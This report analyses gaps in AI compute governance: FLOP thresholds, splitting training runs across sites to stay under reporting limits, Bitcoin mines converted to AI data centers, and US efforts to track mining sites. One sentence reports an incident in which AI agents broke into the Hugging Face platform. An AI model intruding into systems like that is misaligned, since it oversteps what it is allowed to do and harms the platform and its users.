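# Repurposed Crypto Mines and Decentralized Training as Gaps in Compute Governance

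## What compute governance relies on

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the chips, electricity and buildings used to produce it. "Compute" means computing power. A government that wants to know who is building the most capable AI models can track hardware more easily than ideas, software or data, which are easy to copy and cross borders unnoticed. Developers of large models have so far needed thousands of specialized chips, as much electricity as a town uses and very large buildings, and a handful of companies own most of this infrastructure.

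Two developments may weaken compute governance. Owners of Bitcoin mines, which already have the power connections that AI developers are short of, are turning them into AI data centers. Researchers have also found ways to train a single model at many sites over slow connections, so training may no longer require one very large data center. Neither development breaks any rules, but both could move AI training to places that regulators don't watch, or split it into pieces too small for the rules to cover.

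### Why regulators count chips

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, sets out the legal case for such thresholds. Training a modern AI model requires compute, and the amount is a number that the developer can estimate before training starts and others can verify afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which can't afford to reach it.

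Compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. Training with more compute lowers a model's error rate quite predictably, but the model's capabilities track its error rate less closely and sometimes jump. The article therefore recommends using compute thresholds only as a filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) takes the same view. It proposes that exceeding a threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should inform what the developer has to do next.

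A few companies own most AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, enough for about 80,000 households. Most others can't afford to compete at this scale. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

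But the company that owns chips may not be the one using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out. A regulator who knows who owns a building may still not know whose model is training inside it.

### FLOP, and how to estimate it

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, regardless of where the chips were or how long they ran. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. In print, "FLOPs" can mean either the total or the rate.

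For the usual kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) also uses this factor of six. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported an example from European Union guidance in which a model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

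Outsiders rarely know the parameter count of a company's model, but the European Commission's guidance (2025) also describes how to estimate compute from hardware. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In one example, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, for an estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. At full speed, those hours would have yielded about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Commission's figure implies that the chips ran at roughly half their peak. A regulator who knows how many chips were used and for how long can make this estimate without the developer's help.

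Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts at 8-bit precision where possible, which makes a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Counts from different sources can therefore differ for newer chips, though seldom by enough to change the order of magnitude. A cluster is a group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one job.

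### How big is a big training run?

American lawmakers have mostly used 10^26 FLOP of training compute as the threshold for a frontier model. Reaching it would take about 23,000 H100s running at half their peak speed for 100 days, a typical length for a training run according to Seferis and Fist. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, 23,000 H100s would draw about 26 megawatts.

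The chips this run requires would have made up nearly a quarter of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, but they are now a small fraction of the largest data center. Epoch AI found that the largest single data center grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and a site that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Even the 29% outside the five biggest owners comes to nearly six million, some 250 times what the run requires. Those chips have many owners and most are presumably in use, but the five biggest owners' 71% share is still a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

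Strong models also need less compute than outsiders had assumed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that rules based only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold can miss capable models. He said reliance on that threshold had already kept the rules from covering the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

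In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong forum user backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner than planned. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. That is fair, but the compute they need keeps falling. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. That is a factor of 16 over three years, so a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated.

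Lowering the compute threshold brings more models under the law, but it also means inspectors have to find smaller clusters. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,300 H100s for 100 days and draws under 3 megawatts.

### Model thresholds and facility thresholds

A model threshold is a legal trigger based on the compute used to train a model, while a facility threshold is based on the chips or electrical power at one site. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a model threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its facility threshold put reporting duties on single data centers with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, as JD Supra's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes. That is equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, and no site in Epoch AI's data was that large until September 2024.

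A developer can reach the model threshold without any site reaching the facility threshold, because the first is a total and the second is a rate. A site exactly at the facility threshold, running at half its peak, performs 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. A site with a quarter of the chips takes three months and never has to report as a facility. If the same run is split across ten sites of 2,300 H100s each, every site has about a fortieth of the chips that would trigger the facility threshold, but the model's training compute is still 10^26 FLOP. One section of the order combined the two tests, so that 10^26 FLOP counted only if a single data center of the specified size had performed it. Under that wording, a split run would not have met the model threshold either.

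Where a model threshold stands on its own, splitting a training run has no legal effect. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new training methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. If anything, splitting a run wastes some compute. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites the industry's push for giant data centers as a sign that the loss is substantial.

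Enforcement is difficult because information about a training run is divided. The developer knows the total compute used, but each cloud company knows only its own share, and a landlord who rents out only space and power may know little beyond the electricity bill. If the developer doesn't report the total, someone else has to add up the shares.

### Compute structuring

Splitting a computing job so that each part stays under a reporting threshold is called compute structuring, a term borrowed from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people avoid these reports by making several smaller deposits. Regulators call this structuring, and it is itself an offense. Seferis and Fist draw the parallel with AI. A developer could divide a training run in time, with each stage continuing from the half-trained model the last one produced, or in space, with several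 sites training at once and periodically combining their results. Only dividing a run in space depends on new training methods.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies apply a threshold on total operations, which the companies can calculate from the chip-hours they bill, and said the companies would have to collaborate to limit evasion. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* gave structuring, or splitting up usage to stay below a threshold, as a reason to monitor customers below the threshold as well.

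The seriousness of the problem is disputed. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, anyone who knows a compute threshold can avoid it, because they know how small to make the pieces. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. The Transformer article argues that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across many locations, so the government has few companies to watch. Anyone else would have to lay so much fiber-optic cable between sites that the construction would expose them.

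This reply is good for the very largest runs but weaker for smaller ones. It assumes that frontier models will keep needing far more compute each time, and Anthropic's figures are evidence against that. Kryś and colleagues cite methods that reduce synchronization, the exchange in which sites combine their work into one shared model, by up to a factor of 500, which makes the cable less important too. Transformer concedes that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, needs fewer updates between chips and so is easier to distribute.

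### Distributed or decentralized?

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy debates tend to conflate. In distributed training, one developer trains one model at several sites that it controls or rents. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many independent contributors train one model together over the internet, as happened with INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters from the startup Prime Intellect. The paper's strict definition of "decentralized" also rules out any central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no project had fully met that condition by 2025, so the independence of the contributors is the more useful test.

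Other authors call both "decentralized". Transformer does so when discussing Microsoft linking up its own data centers, and Seferis and Fist apply the word to a single developer who splits a run between cloud accounts. The difference matters a lot to a regulator, because a distributed run has one company behind it, which can file a report and pay a fine. A decentralized run may have contributors in a dozen countries, and it isn't obvious which of them, if any, is the developer. There is also no obvious way to shut it down, because the other machines can carry on when some drop out.

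Epoch AI's public tracker, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The remainder includes many sites the size of the ten above, which would each draw less than 3 megawatts. This raises the question of which training runs a developer or a group of volunteers could split below every threshold, and what evidence, such as chip sales or power use, would still reveal them.

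## How Bitcoin mines become AI data centers

A Bitcoin mine is a building, or a row of sheds, full of machines that guess numbers. The first machine on the worldwide network to guess right earns its owner new bitcoin, and then the guessing starts over. Electricity is the main running cost, so mining companies looked for places where they could buy a lot of it cheaply from a utility. The largest mines draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a big AI data center.

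In late 2023, Ben Gagnon, then chief mining officer of the Canadian company Bitfarms, decided that its electricity supplies were worth more than its mining machines (Tully, 2026, *Meet ‘Captain Keel,’ the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*). He got a model to copy in March 2024, when Core Scientific, one of the biggest miners, agreed to refit a Texas mine and rent it to CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. In this kind of business, called colocation, the owner rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own computers.

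TeraWulf, an American mining company, does both mining and colocation, so its accounts allow a rough comparison of the two. In the third quarter of 2025 it took in $43.4 million from mining and had 245 megawatts (MW) of mining capacity, according to Blockspace's *TeraWulf Q3 earnings*. That is about $0.7 million per megawatt a year, from which TeraWulf had to pay for electricity and machines. The company expects to be collecting rent at a rate of $700 million a year by the end of March 2027, according to Griffin (2026), in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. It should have about 438 MW of AI capacity by then, which works out to $1.6 million per megawatt. This slightly overstates the leases' revenue per megawatt relative to mining, because the leases count only the power that reaches the computers and leave out cooling. But rent doesn't fall with the price of bitcoin, and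 the tenant buys the computers.

### Four sites

The biggest of these deals is for the site of an aluminum smelter that closed in 2022, not a converted mine. On July 6, 2026, TeraWulf (2026) announced that Anthropic had leased the campus, in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years and about $19 billion in rent. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, described the deal as part of a miner's pivot to AI, which is true of the company but not of the site.

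Anthropic's lease covers about 401 MW of "critical IT load", meaning power that reaches the computers. TeraWulf's contract with the local electricity cooperatives is for 482 MW, which leaves about 81 MW for cooling and other overhead. In November 2026 builders were still putting in the pilings, and TeraWulf expected to hand over the halls in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. If Anthropic defaults after the lease begins, Google has agreed to either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the project's debt.

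The mine TeraWulf is converting is Lake Mariner, in Barker, New York, on the grounds of a retired coal power plant. In late 2025 the campus had 245 MW of mining capacity and 22.5 MW of AI capacity. TeraWulf had 81 MW of AI capacity earning revenue there by June 30, 2026 (TeraWulf, 2026), and 102 MW in the third quarter. Griffin reports that the company expected to add 168 MW by the end of the year and another 168 MW by the end of March 2027. Fluidstack, a cloud company, leases the newest working building. Leases brought in $63 million of TeraWulf's $76.2 million of revenue that quarter, so mining is now by far the smaller business.

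Bitfarms is at a much earlier stage. In November 2025 it announced that it would wind down mining over two years and convert a site in Washington State, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025). On April 1, 2026, it moved to the United States and became Keel Infrastructure, with Gagnon as chief executive. It shut the Washington mine, at Moses Lake, that month and started building an 18 MW data center there in September. *What Does Keel Infrastructure Do?* (Sean, 2026), which summarizes the company's securities filings, reports that Keel had no signed lease and no AI capacity earning money at the end of September 2026. Keel expects its first AI revenue in 2027 and still mines in Québec.

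HIVE Digital Technologies has chosen a different business model at its mine in Boden, in northern Sweden. Its subsidiary, BUZZ HPC, sells AI computing to customers, so HIVE doesn't need to find one big tenant. The site has about 32 MW, and HIVE plans to install about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, the graphics processors that most AI developers use. *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden* (Miller, 2026) reports that HIVE reduced mining at Boden in March 2026 to free power and space for AI. The article is weak evidence of what is running there now, because it dates from June 2026 but refers to October 2025 as if it were in the future.

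The table below compares the sites by converting their power into computing capacity at OpenAI's ratio of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the sites' actual capacity will probably be higher.

| Site | Power | H100-equivalents it could run | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | AI capacity in autumn 2026 |
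|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 401 MW | 360,000 | 6 days | None, under construction |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 102 MW | 93,000 | 25 days | 102 MW earning rent |
| Boden, Sweden, if AI used all its power | 32 MW | 29,000 | 80 days | Unclear |
| Moses Lake, Washington | 18 MW | 16,000 | 140 days | None, under construction |
| Boden, with the 2,000 GPUs planned | About 2 MW | 2,000 | Over 3 years | Unclear |

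Hawesville would be far above the reporting threshold for facilities in President Biden's 2023 order, which was 100,000 H100s. Lake Mariner was just under it in September and will pass it when the next building opens. Moses Lake could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under five months with about a sixth of the threshold number of chips.

At the scale HIVE plans, 2,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform nearly 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that Anthropic now recommends. They would need only about 2 MW, or perhaps twice that if they were newer chips that draw more power, so most of Boden's power would be left for mining or for more AI chips later.

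### The machines go first

Bitcoin miners use chips that can perform only the calculation that Bitcoin's guessing game requires. These chips do it far more efficiently than GPUs could, but they can't train a model. Tully writes in a profile of Gagnon that Bitfarms generated its bitcoin with "giant racks of GPUs", a common mistake that matters for compute governance.

The belief that Bitcoin mining machines can run AI may come from Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, which people mined with GPUs until it abandoned mining in 2022. A Bitcoin mine with 100 MW of machines has no AI compute, and converting it doesn't turn those machines into AI chips. The owner sells or scraps them, and someone has to buy new chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Converted mines therefore provide more sites for AI chips without increasing the world's supply of them.

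### What carries over

A mine's main asset is its grid connection. A new data center may wait years for a utility to study its request, build transmission lines and deliver transformers. At Lake Mariner, two 345-kilovolt lines and parts of the substation were left over from the coal plant, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. Hawesville came with five transmission lines, a live substation and more than 250 acres of buildable land. The smelter there had drawn about 480 MW around the clock for forty years.

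Land with industrial zoning is useful too, but the owner may still need permits. Keel had to get land development approvals for its Pennsylvania sites and apply for environmental permits.

The power contract is less certain to carry over. TeraWulf signed a new 15-year agreement for Hawesville in March 2026, but as of August it still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator. Under the agreement, the cooperatives buy electricity on the regional market and pass the full cost on to TeraWulf. They can also cut off the data center before other customers in a grid emergency. Bitcoin miners can easily accept such interruptions because they lose only the bitcoin they would have mined in that time, but an AI tenant needs backup power.

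In Sherbrooke, Québec, power capacity may move from a Bitcoin mine to a data center on a different site. Keel Infrastructure (2026) reported in August that it had a conditional agreement with the local utility to transfer 96 MW of existing capacity and a separate agreement to buy land for the data center. A regulator working from a list of old mine addresses could easily miss the new site.

### What the owner has to build

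Nearly everything else is new. Gagnon planned to demolish Bitfarms' mines and build new plants on the same sites, and Keel took down all its American mining operations before starting construction. At Moses Lake, Keel has received the first modules from Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment.

Most mines cool their machines by blowing outside air through the building. AI chips are packed much closer together than mining machines, partly because they have to exchange data quickly, and the newest ones give off too much heat for fans alone. HIVE is planning liquid cooling at Boden. According to Data Center Frontier, Schneider Electric and Motivair supply TeraWulf's liquid cooling at Lake Mariner as part of a package worth over $290 million that also includes batteries and monitoring software.

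HIVE also wants Boden to meet the Tier III reliability standard, which Miller says requires the site to be up 99.982% of the time, allowing about 95 minutes of downtime a year. Meeting it requires spare power, cooling and network equipment that a typical mine doesn't have. Keel signed a deal for backup power at Moses Lake only in September 2026, five months after the mine closed, according to PowerSecure's *Keel Infra strikes backup power deal for Moses Lake* (2026).

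The network has to change as well. A mine sends and receives very little data, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. An AI data center needs fast links between its chips and usually fiber-optic lines to the outside. Keel was signing its final fiber contracts for three sites in the summer of 2026. Outside connections also affect whether a site could join others in a single training run, although new training methods have made this less of a constraint.

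### What it costs

Excluding the machines, a Bitcoin mine typically costs less than $1 million per megawatt to build, and an AI data center costs around ten times as much. Lake Mariner's AI buildings are costing about $8.9 million per megawatt of critical IT load, according to Griffin. In August 2026, TeraWulf told the state of Kentucky that Hawesville would cost an estimated $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt. By November, the company was telling investors to expect $10 million to $12 million.

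The computers cost more than the building. Anthropic will spend about $10 billion on them at Hawesville, or roughly $25 million per megawatt. TeraWulf bought the site for about $302 million, or about $0.6 million per megawatt. That total includes $200 million in cash, a minority stake for the seller, and fees.

The land and grid connection, which carry over in a conversion, account for only about 2% of what the two companies will spend at Hawesville. Converting a site therefore saves the owner time more than money. Miller says it usually takes up to three years from starting a data center to earning revenue, and HIVE hoped to do it in nine months. TeraWulf closed its purchase of the smelter in February 2026 and had a tenant five months later. If it keeps to its schedule, the first halls will open less than two years after the purchase.

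These figures are for tenants who want very reliable buildings and will sign 20-year leases. A developer who could tolerate interruptions would need less backup equipment, and some methods for training across many sites do tolerate them. It is harder to save money on chips. At Hawesville's prices, the 2,300 H100-equivalents needed for a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days would cost around $60 million, which a mid-sized company could afford but a hobbyist could not.

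### How much has been converted?

Bitcoin miners have brought less AI capacity into operation than announcements suggest. TeraWulf has 401 MW leased at Hawesville and about 438 MW finished or under construction at Lake Mariner, and Keel has utility agreements for 656 MW. Of this total of nearly 1,500 MW, about 102 MW, or 7%, was earning money from AI on September 30, 2026. That is enough power to run roughly 93,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of what chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

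Sean lists five other miners that have made the same shift: Galaxy Digital, Core Scientific, IREN, Cipher Mining and Hut 8. Many of these companies already have named tenants and AI halls built or under construction. Miners' megawatt figures may not be comparable, because they can include power that isn't available yet. Keel advertises a "pipeline" of 2,177 MW, but 1,521 MW of that is expansion power still under study, and only 218 MW is on site today.

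Most mines will probably never become large AI data centers. Keel, for example, abandoned a mine in Argentina after its energy supply stopped in May 2025, and sold one in Paraguay in April 2026. It is keeping its North American sites but has struggled there too. *Bitfarms Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Kearing, 2026) reports that Keel no longer expects to sign three leases by the end of 2026, because new rules in Pennsylvania have delayed permits and negotiations by months. Meanwhile, the company has committed $380 million to suppliers.

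TeraWulf's executives told Data Center Frontier that they look for old industrial sites that used to produce or consume a lot of electricity. Lake Mariner has strong transmission lines because it was a power plant, and the company's next big tenant is going into a smelter. TeraWulf would presumably be buying more ordinary mines if they made good AI campuses. Power can be slow to arrive even at a site with a promised connection. At Muskie, another TeraWulf site in Kentucky, the first 500 MW should start to arrive in 2028, but the next 500 MW depends on new generation, and the gas plant proposed for it isn't due until 2031.

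Gagnon answers that "power is the constraint" and everything else follows from it. He says demand for Keel's sites remains strong, and in August Keel reported that several prospective tenants were negotiating for each of its three main sites. He may be right, but a year after announcing its change of business, the company had still not signed its first tenant.

The skeptics' case is less reassuring for a regulator, though, because it shows only that many mines are too small, too remote or too unreliable for a company like Anthropic. A 5 MW mine with a mediocre internet connection wouldn't attract a $19 billion lease, but it has enough power for a few thousand AI chips.

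### What outsiders can see

A great deal of information about the privately owned Hawesville site is public. TeraWulf told its investors who the tenant was, how much power it would get and when, and how much rent it would pay. An August 2026 executive order from Kentucky's governor required the company to file an energy plan, which gives the cost of Anthropic's computers. The utility regulator opened a case on the power contract, and its staff and the state's attorney general sent two rounds of questions. Local opposition had drawn attention in Washington before Anthropic signed.

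These disclosures came from securities law, which protects investors, and from Kentucky's effort to find out whether households would end up paying for the data center's electricity. None came from AI regulation. An outsider can use the documents to estimate the number of chips at Hawesville to within a factor of about two, but not to learn what Anthropic will do with the chips. TeraWulf expects to have about 95 employees on the site. How much a landlord with staff on site can learn about its tenant's work is a separate question.

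Even a tenant's name may not reveal who is using the chips. Fluidstack rents at Lake Mariner, but its business is providing computing to others. Anthropic has said it is developing data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, and Lake Mariner may be one of them.

Smaller sites can be visible too, at least for now. Bitfarms' 18 MW site at Moses Lake was less than 1% of the power the company hoped to develop, but it made the news because it was the company's first conversion and investors wanted to see progress. A company with a dozen larger leases would have little reason to announce another 18 MW, let alone 3 MW. HIVE, which sells computing through its own subsidiary, can fill a hall without signing a lease that anyone would report.

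Privately owned mines can disclose even less. *Cracks in the crypto world?* (Amir, 2026) reports that AiOnX, a data center developer, is paying $500 million for a major stake in the Bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets and plans to turn its sites into AI cloud centers. Genesis is private, so it doesn't have to publish the kind of quarterly reports that let outsiders work out what Keel and TeraWulf are running. AiOnX wants to lease to the largest cloud companies, and some of those leases will probably become public. The sites to worry about are the ones those companies turn down. An owner who buys a few thousand chips for such a site needs no tenant and perhaps no new power line, so the outsiders most likely to know about it are the chip seller and the electric utility.

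A Bitcoin mine that switches to AI chips wouldn't attract attention for its power use, because everyone already expects it to use a lot, and the utility may not notice much of a change. By contrast, when Gagnon ran his Ethereum mine in his girlfriend's parents' house in Taipei, the house used ten times as much electricity as a typical home, and police who suspected a marijuana farm raided it about once a week.

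## What US authorities know about mining sites

In January 2024 the US government began counting the country's Bitcoin mines, but it abandoned the effort five weeks later. A compute regulator could have used the finished list to find buildings with enough electricity for AI chips before anyone installed the chips. Officials instead have partial information about mines, which each office collected for its own purposes, none of them related to AI.

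### The emergency survey

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, wanted a count of crypto mines because mining had grown quickly, especially after China cracked down on it in 2021. Members of Congress were asking for mandatory disclosure of miners' energy use. Grid planners were worried because miners in Texas alone had asked to connect 41,000 MW of demand.

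No one knew exactly how much electricity the mines used. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) gave a preliminary estimate of 0.6% to 2.3% of US consumption. The agency based this on a Cambridge University research center's estimate of Bitcoin's worldwide electricity use and assumed that the US share was 38%, a figure that was already two years old.

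EIA also tried to count individual mines. Its staff found 137 sites by searching trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' answers to letters from Congress. They could estimate the maximum power of 101 of them, which came to 10,275 MW, but had both a location and a capacity for only 52. If the 101 mines ran at 80% of their maximum, they would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year, which is within the range of the first estimate (25 to 91). The estimate of national use is therefore probably about right, but it doesn't show where the mines are.

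At OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 10,275 MW would run more than nine million H100-equivalents, nearly half of what chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A small fraction of that power would be enough for a large training run.

The sites with known capacity averaged about 100 MW, but the list was compiled from news and company reports, which are likely to favor large sites. Many mines are much smaller. The American mining company CleanSpark had 33 sites totaling 1,027 MW in late 2025, or about 31 MW each, according to The Bitcoin Pulse (2025). Its five sites in Mississippi averaged 13 MW. Truthout reports that small mines often need no local permit and move around to find cheaper power.

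On January 26, 2024, the White House budget office gave EIA emergency approval to conduct a mandatory monthly survey of crypto miners from February through July. The survey covered 82 companies (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*). The emergency approval let EIA skip the months-long process of publishing a proposed survey and taking comments, which agencies normally have to complete first.

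Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on February 22. They complained of "sloppy government process" and "invasive government data collection", according to Baker McKenzie (2024), a law firm. They also argued that the survey would force them to reveal proprietary information that EIA had no lawful authority to collect, KERA News (2024) reported. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the two sides settled on March 1. EIA agreed to end the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with a 60-day comment period, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Final Agreement On EIA Emergency Survey Released*.

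The miners' best argument was about procedure. Federal law allows the faster process only if the normal one would cause public harm, and Gray Reed, the miners' law firm, says EIA never showed that it would. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, replied in a court brief that EIA needed the data in time to prevent power outages the following winter. The worry is reasonable, but EIA itself said the rapid growth had started in 2019, which makes it harder to call the situation an emergency in 2024.

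The argument that EIA lacks authority looks weaker. Truthout points out that federal law lets EIA demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption". A mine that uses as much power as a town would seem to qualify, but the case settled before the court ruled on the question. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as something the federal government could do.

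### Texas's register of large mines

Texas had more success with a narrower aim. A 2023 state law required the state's utility regulator to register large mines so that the grid operator, ERCOT, could plan for them. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), ERCOT estimated by July 2024 that mines on its grid could draw up to 2,600 MW. That is about a sixteenth of the capacity miners had asked to connect.

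The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, from November 2024, requires the operator of a mine to register it if the site needs more than 75 MW in total and the operator can choose to switch off at least 10% of the site's peak demand. The operator must register a new mine within one working day after its power comes on.

The form covers much of what a compute regulator would want to know about a building. The operator has to name its parent company, its principals and the owner of the property, and give the site's address, its size and whether the structures are movable. The operator must also report last year's peak load and total consumption, along with the peak it expects in each of the next five years. It has 30 days to report any change. Failing to register can cost the operator up to $25,000 a day but doesn't stop the mine from operating.

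MARA Holdings, another large miner, wanted the commission to drop most of the questions about each site, including who owns the property and how much power the mine used last year. It called them too detailed and said the answers would offer "little information of value". MARA and the Texas Blockchain Council also asked the commission to label the filings confidential. The commission declined, but said the public would have no access to the online register and that it would not disclose competitively sensitive information unless the law required it. It added that most of the information was already public somewhere.

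The commission has the better case on the burden, because a company that buys 75 MW of electricity knows who its landlord is. The commission also had a good reason to ask, since Texas officials had been losing track of mines when they changed hands. Both sides got something on confidentiality, but outside researchers can't use the resulting register.

The size limit is a bigger problem for compute governance, because mines of 75 MW or less don't have to register. A 75 MW site could run about 68,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in five weeks. The Sierra Club asked the commission to encourage smaller mines to register voluntarily, but the commission refused because its staff would have had to manage "patchwork data" that nobody was obliged to update. The rule also covers only mines that buy retail electricity, so a mine that generates all its own power appears to be exempt.

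### When a mine stops being a mine

In comments on the Texas rule, the company Satoshi Energy asked how a mine could leave the register if its owner used the power for something else. The commission answered that the operator could let the registration lapse.

A gradual conversion from mining to AI would be hard to track. A site stays on the register as long as it does some mining and meets the two size tests, and the form doesn't include the share of power that goes to mining. Satoshi Energy suggested tracking that share, which would have let officials see AI replace mining year by year, but the commission rejected the idea. Because AI tenants want steady power, a site might also fall below the 10% threshold while part of it is still mining.

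Registrations expire every March 1, and the commission's staff must send ERCOT a list of the ones that operators haven't renewed by the following January 31. Checking each site on the list could show which mines had closed and which had become data centers, but the rule doesn't require anyone to do this.

In 2025 Texas passed a broader law, Senate Bill 6, that covers very large electricity users whatever they do with the power. Its connection standards apply by default to sites of 75 MW or more that want a new or larger grid connection. A developer building an AI data center of that size from scratch must meet them. An owner who keeps a mine's existing connection and only changes the computers apparently doesn't have to, so a converted mine can stop being subject to the mining rules without becoming subject to these standards. Large-load rules in other states may have a similar gap, because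 many of them are meant to weed out speculative projects, according to *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026), and a mine that already has its power isn't speculative.

In July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for data centers that use 50 MW or more. Greenidge Generation, which mines bitcoin at a power plant on Seneca Lake, had meanwhile renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and asked for another 200 MW from the grid to become a data center. Misdary (2026) reports in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* that the state's environmental department would not say whether the pause applied, only that it had received no application for a change of use. Vulcan could hardly add 200 MW unnoticed, but a mine that converted without adding power might never need to apply.

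### The mine beside the missile base

In June 2022, MineOne bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and built a Bitcoin mine there. The land is within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which has nuclear missiles. MineOne's ultimate majority owners were Chinese nationals.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks, can review land deals near such bases. But neither MineOne nor the seller told it about this one. CFIUS has a team that looks for unreported deals, and it investigated only after a tip from the public, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024). The tip reportedly came from Microsoft, which has a data center nearby, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency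 Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*.

People in Wyoming already knew about the mine. A local economic development group had sold MineOne the land, and the electric utility had agreed to supply up to 45 MW, expandable to 75 MW, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). A former business partner, who says Chinese-run companies pushed him out of the project, had been warning state lawmakers of a "Chinese takeover", according to *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (Jean, 2024). If AI chips had replaced the mining machines, they could have performed 10^26 FLOP in about eight weeks using 45 MW.

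On May 13, 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell its mining site, almost two years after the company bought the property. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024), gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and buildings and 120 days to sell. Until the sale, federal employees could inspect the site, copy its records, audit its computer systems and question its staff.

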